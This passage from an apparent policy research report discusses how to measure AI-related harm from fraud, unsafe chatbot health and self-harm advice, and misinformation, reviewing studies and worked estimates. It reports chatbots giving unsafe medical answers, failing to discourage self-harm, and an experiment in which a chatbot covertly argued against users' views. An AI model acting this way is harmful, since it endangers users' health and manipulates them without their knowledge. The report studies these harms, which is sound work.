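For individuals, the survey covered six types of crime, and the average loss was $49 per adult. The paper scales this up to account for crimes the survey left out. The six types made up about 30% of individual complaints to the FBI in 2019 but 14% by 2024, as investment scams grew. The paper lists 14% among its inputs but divides by 30%. Using 14% would raise individual losses from roughly $200 billion to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion, well above the narrower range.

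The Consumer Federation of America's figure of $148 billion for the United States includes losses by businesses, and also complaints that gave no US state, some of them from abroad. Its state-by-state figures add up to $134 billion. Subtracting the $148 billion from the $200 billion that individuals lose worldwide would therefore understate what individuals lose in other countries.

A fairer comparison uses only the American part of the GovAI calculation, before the team scaled it to the world by GDP. That estimate is about $55 billion with the 30% figure and $117 billion with the 14% figure. The $117 billion estimate is fairly close to the Federation's total without business email compromise, about $127 billion. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because both calculations use FBI complaints and neither measures unreported investment fraud directly.

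### Why a rise caused by AI could go unseen

The baseline's confidence interval is $900 billion wide, which helps explain why Lukosiute and colleagues concluded that the data would not directly show a rise caused by AI. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, a level of damage that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic, but even that is small compared with the interval. A 0.2% rise would add $1 billion, a threshold used in California's SB 53, and would be even harder to detect.

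A survey can still show whether fraud is growing, even if its estimate of the level is uncertain, as long as its error stays constant. The main obstacle is then sample size. Bank and card fraud accounted for $38 of the $49 average loss, but only about 108 of the 10,000 respondents had lost money to it. Two surveys of that size could not reliably distinguish a 20% increase in victims from chance. About 40,000 respondents a year would probably be enough, and a national statistical office could afford that. Detecting a 20% increase in losses would take many more respondents, because a few very large losses dominate the average.

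Such a survey would still not show why fraud had risen. The GovAI team therefore suggests watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in the workforce of fraud operations. Workforce changes could be especially informative. The United Nations estimates that criminals may be forcing around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. If AI replaced these workers, the number of captives might fall while fraud continued, but gangs might want more of them if AI made each one more productive. The captives' suffering is also a harm of fraud that totals of victims' losses leave out.

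### Comparing fraud between countries

To compare another country with the United States, the ministry would need comparable figures for total fraud, but national sources measure different things. The UK survey behind the GovAI estimate measures the cost of each business's worst incident, including repairs and staff time, while the FBI mainly records money that victims sent to criminals. An Australian survey reports average losses after recoveries, but from only 40 respondents, and it seems to mix personal and work-related cases. A Dutch survey measures the number of victims but not their losses. These descriptions of the three surveys come from Lukosiute and colleagues, who found only the British one suitable for their estimate.

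Even a shared complaints system would not guarantee a fair comparison. Americans in every state can file with the same FBI centre, yet Alaska had 434 complaints per 100,000 people in 2025 and Iowa had 168. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies both states' losses by 7.1, which doesn't change the ranking of states. If Alaskans are simply more likely to complain, the ranking is still wrong. The problem would be worse between countries, because trust in the police also varies, as does whether banks require a police report before they refund victims.

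Countries would also have to agree on when a case involves AI. One police force might follow the FBI and rely on the victim's account. A second might require an investigator to find evidence, and a third might count every case of a type in which fraudsters commonly use AI. The choice of rule can affect the count more than any real difference in fraud. In the American data, 4,356 investment complaints mention AI, but about 62,000 concern cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI associates with synthetic media. Applied to the same complaints, the third rule would give a count about 14 times as high as the first. If Norway used the first rule and Kenya the third, their AI shares could not be compared.

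### Deepfakes and cloned voices

Mengesha and colleagues, who developed the framework for comparing trends in harm and exposure, had the same difficulty with deepfake investment scams. They asked how many US residents exposed to such scams lost money in 2024 and in 2025. In the AI Incident Database, they found 13 matching incidents for 2024 and 21 for 2025. The number of people harmed in the 2025 incidents could have been anywhere from 23 to 970,166.

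The researchers turned to the FBI's figures for investment fraud, where complaints grew by a factor of about 1.5 and losses by a factor of 1.3. Harm was therefore probably increasing. But these figures cover all investment fraud, and the FBI didn't report AI-related cases separately for 2024, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the growth involved deepfakes.

Exposure was even harder to measure, because the researchers needed the number of deepfake scam attempts aimed at Americans, including failed ones. Security companies reported a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide between 2023 and 2024, and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts on contact centres between 2024 and 2025. Neither figure measures attempts on the American public, and detections also rise when companies get better at spotting deepfakes.

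If the number of victims grew by a factor of 1.5 and attempts by a factor of 4, the harm rate per attempt fell by more than 60%. With the same growth in victims, the rate rose by a quarter if attempts grew by a factor of only 1.2. Mengesha and colleagues thought exposure had probably grown faster than the number of victims, which would make the scams less successful per attempt, but they marked the question unclassifiable because they could not support that guess with numbers.

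They could classify voice-clone fraud only by counting the broad population at risk as exposed, rather than the people fraudsters targeted. They call this a weak denominator. It would include every pensioner with a telephone, even those who never received a cloned-voice call.

Their attempt to classify cyberattacks on large financial firms shows how much the AI-involved share depends on who judges it. They defined AI involvement as any use of AI in support of an attack, and assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve it. That would put the share near 100%, whereas only 2.2% of FBI complainants mentioned AI. Both figures could be accurate under their own definitions. An attack by a gang that used a chatbot to tidy up its code would count under the first definition, although it might have succeeded just as well without AI.

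### Evidence for an attributable fraction

The FBI's figures cannot show how much fraud AI caused, even if every victim's account is correct. The average loss in investment complaints that mention AI is about $145,000, compared with $117,000 in the rest. In confidence and romance fraud, the average is lower in complaints that mention AI, at $30,000 compared with $40,000. AI probably doesn't make romance fraudsters less effective, so the victims and gangs in the two groups likely differ in other ways, as in the earlier example of professionals and amateurs.

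A better estimate could begin with a random sample of a few thousand complaints, including ones that don't mention AI. Investigators would examine the messages, recordings and any seized devices, and record whether the fraudsters had used AI and for what. Comparing their findings with the victims' accounts would show how often victims recognise AI when it was used and how often they suspect it when it wasn't. Investigators couldn't settle every case, because a good synthetic voice on an unrecorded call leaves little to examine.

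The next step would be to measure how much AI increases a scam's chance of success. Researchers could send harmless imitation scams to people who had agreed to take part in a study, and choose at random which ones to produce with AI, so that differences in skill between gangs would not affect the comparison. But people who click on a fake link in a study have not handed over their savings, and an investment scam can take weeks of conversation, so the result might apply better to phishing than to the frauds that cost the most.

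Neither step would show whether AI lets fraudsters make more attempts, which may be its main effect. The FBI says AI helps investment scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Records seized from scam centres could show how many people each worker contacted before and after the centre adopted AI. Researchers might also use the timing of new products. If a voice-cloning service added Norwegian a year after Swedish, they could compare how distress scams changed in Norway and Sweden, provided that fraudsters had no other good tool.

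If AI makes an investment scam 1.5 times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, a third of the $632 million, about $210 million, is attributable to it. That is 2.4% of reported investment losses. If investigators found AI in cases that accounted for half of all investment losses, the same calculation would raise the estimate to $1.4 billion, or 17%. Both figures would be higher if AI also led scammers to make more attempts.

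An estimate from the United States might not apply elsewhere. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that spending on cybersecurity is concentrated in large companies and wealthy countries, so AI may strengthen their defences while small firms and poorer countries face better-equipped fraudsters without the same protection. AI could then account for a larger share of fraud in Kenya than in Norway, even if fraudsters used the same tools in both.

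## Unsafe advice from chatbots: from conversations to lost years of life

The harm from a chatbot's dangerous health advice is illness or death, so DALYs should suit it better than they suit stolen money. In principle, a ministry could estimate the burden by multiplying five quantities.

DALYs lost = health conversations × share with an unsafe answer × share of those answers acted on × added risk of harm × DALYs per case

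Published figures exist for the first three. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people a week who discuss their health with ChatGPT. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers four chatbots gave to questions that patients ask in primary care. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.

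*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate for GPT-4o. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to it for 20 minutes, most of them about health, careers or relationships. Only 22 people, about 1%, would have received a potentially harmful message if the researchers had not filtered the replies. Everyday personal questions are probably easier to answer safely than medical ones, and people reviewed only the messages that an automated grader had flagged, so the study may have missed some harmful ones. A ministry's estimate could therefore change more than tenfold depending on which study it used, even for the same model.

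Two to three weeks later, 73% of the participants who had discussed health said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The filter had removed the harmful replies, so this figure covers only ordinary advice. People may be more suspicious of a dangerous suggestion.

Suppose one million people ask a health question, 5% get an unsafe answer, and 73% of those act on it. If acting on it kills one in 1,000 of these 36,500 people, about 37 die. If it kills one in 100,000, probably none die. Nobody appears to have measured this added risk.

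### The American self-harm estimate

The most detailed calculation of the early steps, in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, concerns suicide and self-harm. It asks in how many conversations a year chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. No public source gives this number, so the researchers built it up in steps:

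1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Scaling up gives about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
3. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to every chatbot and every week.
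4. From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60% of responses in these conversations were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with undesired responses (harm) | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired share (harm rate) | 60% | About 33% | × 0.55 |

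The harm rate fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. The paper prints this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its conclusion is right. Because exposure rose while the harm rate fell, the trend counts as Mitigating. The researchers give this classification a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating, after allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate.

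The annual totals don't show that the trend reversed during 2025. If the number of users grew steadily through the year, the same assumptions give roughly 640,000 undesired responses in July and 130,000 in December. At December's level of use and an 8% share, there would be about 1.5 million in a full year, fewer than in 2024. But use has kept growing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

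### How far the assumptions hold

The 60% figure matters most, because it applies to all of 2024 and produces about four-fifths of the 2025 total. It comes from tests on "challenging" conversations, which OpenAI selects because they are likely to draw a bad response. The company warns that the tests' error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so applying them to all conversations probably overstates the harm. If the true shares were a tenth as large, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

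These tests may also count a response as undesired when its advice isn't unsafe. OpenAI rates responses on several safety conditions, so a response could discourage self-harm and still fail, perhaps because it left out a crisis line. Even clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of the responses they rated.

An error that inflated every share equally would not change the trend, but the assumed improvement may be too large. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut non-compliant responses about self-harm by 65% in real use, which fits the assumed fall from 20% to 8%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also gives scores that imply a smaller fall, from about 13% to 7%. There is less evidence for the assumed earlier drop from 60% to 20%, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 52% fewer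 undesired responses, while the assumed shares imply 87% fewer. If the improvement were 52% from August onwards, the 2025 total would be about 5.1 million.

Extending OpenAI's figures to every other company is also risky. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so a growing part of the estimate covers products for which nobody has published such data. If the other chatbots had stayed at 60% while ChatGPT improved as assumed, the 2025 total would be about 5.2 million. With both changes, it would be about 5.9 million, and the harm rate would have fallen by only about a fifth from its 2024 level.

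An average over all users could also miss that things are getting worse for teenagers, who figure in most of the high-profile deaths. Character.AI, a companion service popular with teenagers, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users in the same period, and its characters tend to agree with users. That a safeguard exists is weak evidence that it works. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found the alerts had failed.

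The 0.15% could be too low or too high. It leaves out people who mention suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent, although the researchers' question includes them. It may also include people who were never at risk, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to detect more real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users and OpenAI did not correct for this, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms.

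### From undesired responses to deaths

The estimate of four million undesired responses doesn't cover what happened to the people who received them, so it doesn't measure a burden of disease. The figures below illustrate how much that burden depends on the added risk, and should not be read as estimates. The last column assumes that each death occurred at age 30, which adds about 57 years of life lost per death.

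| Added deaths per undesired response | Deaths from 4 million responses | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| One per million | 4 | About 230 |
| One per 10,000 | 400 | About 23,000 |

The 2025 data are consistent with both rows, although a ministry would treat the first as a minor problem and the second as an emergency. Neither row includes injuries or periods of severe distress, which would add years lived with disability.

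The risk may also vary from one response to the next. In several of the publicised deaths, the person had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. If the danger builds up over months in a small group of users, the number of people in long, deteriorating exchanges would be a better measure than the number of conversations. We can't get that number from the estimate, because the same person can be counted every week.

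People who tell a chatbot about suicidal plans are already at high risk. Some will die after such a conversation whatever the chatbot wrote, so counting every user who died would greatly overstate the number who died because of the chatbot's response. Good responses may also prevent deaths, which would reduce the net harm. On the researchers' figures, about 8 million conversations in 2025 had desired responses. If each of these lowered the risk of death by half as much as an undesired response raised it, the two effects would cancel out. In 2024, only about 1.6 million conversations had desired responses, and each would have needed to lower the risk by one and a half times as much as an undesired response raised it.

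### Trials of chatbot health advice

For physical illness, experiments can at least show whether people make worse decisions with a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested 1,298 UK adults on one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants named possible conditions and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search.

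Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. Users chose the right action, which matters more for health, in at most 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Two users described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

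More than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong action, but so did more than half of the people without chatbots, which means most of the wrong choices would probably have happened anyway. But with 600 responses per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, which would be a lot of people among 230 million a week. The models tested are also old by now, and the participants were not actually ill.

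*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 clinician-written cases under 16 sets of conditions, without human users. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use, because the tool is meant to be used with follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026). That is a fair objection, although the models in Bean and colleagues' study did worse in conversation than when they had all the facts at once. The test also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients would have judged the emergencies better on their own.

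Better design may reduce some of these problems. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent built to prepare patients for a doctor's appointment. The study was offered to 5,960 American adults. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used the chatbot, and clinicians rated all three similarly safe. But every participant used AI and answered the survey right after the conversation, so the study cannot show whether AI improved anyone's health.

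### Whether people act on the advice

Fewer people may have followed the health advice than the 73% who said they did. In the same experiment, 59.5% of people who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so some answers may reflect politeness or a loose idea of what following advice means. The experiment found no lasting difference in well-being between the groups. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Its participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made the same real donations whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. Donating is very different from making medical decisions, but the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that evidence on whether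 people follow chatbots' health advice is also based largely on what they intend to do.

Chen and colleagues observed behaviour directly. In June and July 2025, they randomly offered a chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with 117 doctors at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, and linked its logs to medical records. Their analysis covers 11,666 visits. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had access.

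Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. For patients who used it, the estimated effects were a 27-point reduction in prescriptions and a 16-point increase in tests. These changes match the chatbot's advice, since it attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and recommended tests without reservations in 94.5% of its mentions of them.

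A physician would probably call most of those replies safe, yet together they led to about 270 fewer visits with a prescription. The five-step chain would miss this effect because it starts from unsafe answers. Fewer prescriptions could be good, since Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, or bad if some patients needed the medicine. Return visits within two weeks fell slightly, but the drop was only marginally significant, and Chen and colleagues do not claim it means better health.

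### When the alternative is no doctor

In Sichuan, people used the chatbot in addition to seeing a doctor. Elsewhere, they may use it instead of seeing a doctor, or have no other source of advice. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, report an average of 12.8 general practitioners per 10,000 people in Western Europe, 2.77 in China and 0.9 in Eastern Africa. The table uses only invented numbers to show how such differences could change the harm caused by one chatbot.

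| Without the chatbot, people would | Harmed per 10,000 people | Share in a country with many doctors | Share in a country with few doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a doctor or nurse | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Search the web | 15 | 40% | 30% |
| Do nothing | 30 | 10% | 60% |

Without the chatbot, 11.5 people per 10,000 would come to harm in the first country and 23 in the second. If 15 per 10,000 come to harm with it in both countries, the chatbot causes a net 3.5 cases per 10,000 in the first and prevents a net 8 in the second. The ministry's table would therefore show net harm in the first country and net benefit in the second, even though the chatbot's error rate is the same in both. If the chatbot were less reliable in the second country's language and 25 per 10,000 came to harm, it would cause a net 2 cases per 10,000 there too.

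The number of doctors in a country is not enough to estimate the shares in the table. An uninsured American may be unable to afford a doctor even where there are many, and a Norwegian at three in the morning may have to choose between a chatbot and waiting. A statistical office could ask a sample of users what they would have done without the chatbot. Chatbot outages could provide a check on the answers. If many users would otherwise have phoned a nurse helpline, calls to helplines should rise during an outage.

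There is still little direct evidence that chatbots benefit people where care is scarce. Li and colleagues tested a chatbot with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them rural. They had wanted a comparison group that received ordinary care, but there were too few primary care doctors, and providers were reluctant to have their routine practice recorded. Both groups therefore used the chatbot, and one also received short video lessons on using it.

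The lessons raised participants' scores for awareness of their own health needs from 2.34 to 2.95, though scores rose less among rural participants than urban ones. Both groups rated the chatbot above 4 out of 5 for usefulness compared with their usual primary care, and reviewers found no unsafe replies. These results are encouraging, but they measure awareness and opinion. Measuring how much illness the chatbot prevented would require a comparison with ordinary care or no care.

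### Studies that could supply the missing link

John Mafi, a UCLA Health physician quoted by Advisory Board, wants controlled trials before companies release tools that affect such decisions. The Sichuan experiment is a good model because it assigned access to the chatbot at random and combined conversation logs with medical records. But it was far too small to measure deaths. Patients used the chatbot before only 998 visits, so a risk of one death per 10,000 uses would lead to about 0.1 deaths. If 10 in 10,000 people would die anyway, a trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to detect one more death per 10,000.

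Trials can avoid this problem by measuring an earlier step. Researchers could record how many hours sooner or later patients with urgent symptoms reach a hospital when they use a chatbot. They could then use existing research on delayed treatment to estimate the effect on deaths and disability.

No ethical trial could assign suicidal people to a chatbot known to respond badly. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 could serve as one of the natural experiments that Parikh and colleagues recommend, because OpenAI's figures suggest that it sharply reduced bad responses. Researchers could compare how hospital visits for self-harm changed after the update in groups that used ChatGPT heavily and groups that hardly used it. Deaths alone would probably be too few to reveal an effect. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, the number would vary by about 220 through chance, so even 400 extra deaths would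 be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

Parikh and colleagues also list target trial emulation, in which researchers analyse ordinary records as if they came from a trial, with fixed rules for who enters and when follow-up starts. With users' consent, researchers could take people whose conversations showed suicidal intent, group them by whether they received a desired or undesired response, and link both groups to hospital and death registers. The main danger is that chatbots may fail most often in conversations with the most distressed people. Researchers would therefore have to match people on what they wrote before the response, which requires the full conversation as well as a label from the company.

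Norway could probably do this sooner than Kenya, because its health registers cover the whole population. But a Norwegian result would describe people who can usually reach a crisis service. To fill in Kenya's row, researchers would need at least one study in a place where many users have nobody else to ask.

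## Misinformation: from content seen to harm done

Misinformation is harder to measure than fraud or unsafe advice, because it does harm only after someone believes it and acts on it. The person harmed may never have seen it. If a father reads that the measles vaccine is dangerous and decides against it, his daughter may catch measles and pass it to a baby who is too young for the vaccine. If the baby died, the death certificate would list measles, and nobody would have a reason to report an AI incident. When a false claim misleads voters, there may be no identifiable victim.

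*What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* describes a measles outbreak in Samoa that had several causes. In July 2018, two children died after nurses mixed their measles vaccine with the wrong substance. Campaigners on Facebook then urged parents not to vaccinate, and vaccination coverage fell to 31%. The outbreak began in September 2019 and caused over 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a country of 200,000 people. The accident would have frightened many parents even without Facebook, so misinformation was probably responsible for only some of the deaths, and we can't tell from the death records how many.

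### Multiplying exposure by effect

Researchers can estimate the total effect of some content without tracing individual cases if they know how many people saw it and how much it changed their behaviour on average.

Change in behaviour = people exposed × average effect per person exposed

The method comes from a 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who examined vaccine content on Facebook during the first three months of the American COVID-19 vaccine rollout. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the steps. The team first ran randomised experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The only quality that reliably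 predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damages health. The team used these results to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook, then multiplied each prediction by the link's number of views.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did the most damage per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Far more people saw unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, many of them from mainstream outlets. The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all flagged links. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scrolled past probably read only the headline.

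According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged sceptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. False claims lowered intentions by about 1.5 points when people saw them, and the flagged links had 8.7 million views among 233 million users. Averaged over all users, that is a drop of about 0.06 points (8.7 million × 1.5 ÷ 233 million), close to the published 0.05.

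The team also estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical content. A fall of 2.28 points among 233 million users would be about 5.3 million people, so the team presumably allowed for people who don't act on their intentions.

A ministry that counted only content fact-checkers had judged false would have captured about 2% of this effect. It could likewise miss much of the harm from AI if it counted deepfakes and left out chatbot summaries that are accurate but misleading. A broader definition would require someone to decide when a true story counts as misinformation, and a report of a rare death after vaccination can be legitimate news.

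The method also adds up views as if each one had the same effect. The average user had about 12 vaccine-related views, and the twelfth headline may well have changed fewer minds than the first. People in a survey also pay more attention to a headline than people scrolling through Facebook do. Even in experiments, the effects are often hard to find. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) found that seeing one piece of true or false vaccine information did not significantly change people's willingness to get vaccinated. A consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes from a mixed set of experiments that the average effect on intentions is small.

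Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) have since applied similar reasoning to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They treat persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. But nobody appears to have combined view counts with measured effects for the AI-generated content that a whole country saw.

### What AI persuasion experiments measure

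Experiments on AI have mostly measured the second factor, the effect on people who are exposed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, the persuader argued for a position on British policy. AI raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. AI also raised about three times as much money for a charity as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

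The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied falsehoods more directly by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. The chatbot could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory.

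The effects on policy views also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A ministry would therefore need to know how long before a vaccination appointment or election people saw the content.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also measured how often people are exposed. The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

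The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive index of three questions showed a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open one. Exposure was low even though the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily and added features to encourage it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

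These results provide a rare check on multiplying exposure by effect. About half of the covert group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Multiplying that share by the 21-point effect predicts a shift of about 11 points, far more than the 1 point observed. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a full conversation, and the text about basic income had a median length of 54 words in the covert conversations, compared with 212 in the open one. An estimate can therefore be badly wrong even when exposure and effect are both measured well, if the experiment tests a different kind of exposure from the one people have in ordinary life.

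Neither study measures the harm to a population. Changing an opinion about basic income or donating to charity isn't a harm. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in conversations, so their results don't show how often such conversations happen without payment. Velez and colleagues observed more ordinary use, but they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and nobody knows how many commercial chatbots carry covert instructions, if any do. Neither study shows the effects on people the participants later talked to. Parikh and colleagues compare such short experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory.

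Comparing AI with human persuaders helps estimate AI's causal share. If a campaign would otherwise have hired professional canvassers, AI's contribution is the difference between its effect and theirs, about 6 points right after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference of 1.5 points when they compared AI with all the human persuaders months later.

### From views to deaths

To estimate deaths from vaccine misinformation, a ministry would have to add several steps to the method. The numbers in this example are invented.

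| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 million | 10 million |
| Fall in vaccination among them | 0.05 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Missed vaccinations | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Deaths, at one per 1,000 missed vaccinations | 5 | 50 |
| Deaths due to AI, at 20% of the effect | 1 | 10 |

The fall in vaccination is the least certain step in the estimate. Most experiments measure people's intentions, usually right after they see the content, and the effect on actual vaccinations may be too small to observe. If 70% of people would normally get vaccinated, a trial would need about 130,000 people in each group to reliably detect a fall of 0.5 percentage points. To detect a fall of 0.05 points, it would need about 13 million in each group, which is more than the number of people exposed in the example.

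The range of 1 to 10 deaths reflects uncertainty about only this step. Suppose the number of people exposed could also be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the death rate by a factor of 5 and AI's share by a factor of 3. If all the errors were in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.03 deaths or as high as 300. Independent errors would partly cancel out, and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a more reasonable range of about 0.3 to 34 deaths. That is still a hundredfold range, which is too wide to rank countries unless they differ enormously.

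Some of the errors would also differ between countries. One missed vaccination rarely leads to a death where nearly everyone else is immune, but it is much more dangerous where coverage has fallen to 31%, as it did in Samoa. The death rate also has to include deaths among people infected by those who went unvaccinated.

AI's share of the harm is also a guess. A platform could sample posts and estimate how many AI wrote, but people might have written similar posts without it. Poynter (2024) notes that major foreign influence operations around the 2024 US election relied on actors instead of AI. A staged video might persuade about as many people as a deepfake, in which case using AI would add little harm.

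### False claims in an election

This kind of accounting may not work for elections, because a small change in the effect of misinformation can change the winner. Suppose a fake video of a candidate reaches 2 million voters before an election she would otherwise win by 30,000 votes. If 0.5% of them switch to her opponent, her margin shrinks by 20,000 and she still wins by 10,000. If 1% switch, it shrinks by 40,000 and she loses by 10,000. Doubling the effect changes who governs everyone in the country, including people who never saw the video. Doubling the effect of vaccine misinformation, by contrast, roughly doubles the number of deaths, at least when the effect is small.

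There is a good case for estimating the number of changed votes anyway. Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. Counting every vote changed by a falsehood would also let a statistical office avoid judging which candidate would have governed better. But the office would have to leave out votes that changed because a chatbot gave accurate information.

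Surveys could also track trust in elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that American election officials worry that AI-generated content will undermine public trust, which they consider their most valuable asset. A fake can reduce trust without changing any votes. Experts quoted in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worry that voters will start to doubt real footage. Asking a chatbot may not help them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracies but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

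A fall in trust is hard to attribute to AI, since scandals and ordinary political attacks also reduce trust. Some loss of trust may be reasonable if there are more fakes. Repeated surveys could show whether trust fell more among people who had seen a particular fake, but those people may have been less trusting to begin with.

Others would argue that no such count captures what is wrong with deceiving voters. A woman who believes the fake video but votes as she had planned is not counted as a changed vote, yet someone has lied to her to control her vote. If the video backfires and helps the candidate it attacks, a count of votes lost would record a benefit. The deception also interferes with a decision that belongs to all the voters together, so adding up effects on individuals may miss this harm.

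This seems to be a sound objection to measuring the wrong by the number of votes changed. The estimate is still useful, because a government deciding how to protect an election needs to know whether a fake moved a hundred votes or a hundred thousand. The ministry could publish estimates of exposure, changed votes and trust, and list serious deceptions separately, whatever their effect. To convert them into the same unit as deaths, it would also have to judge what a fair election is worth.

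### Does demand limit the harm?

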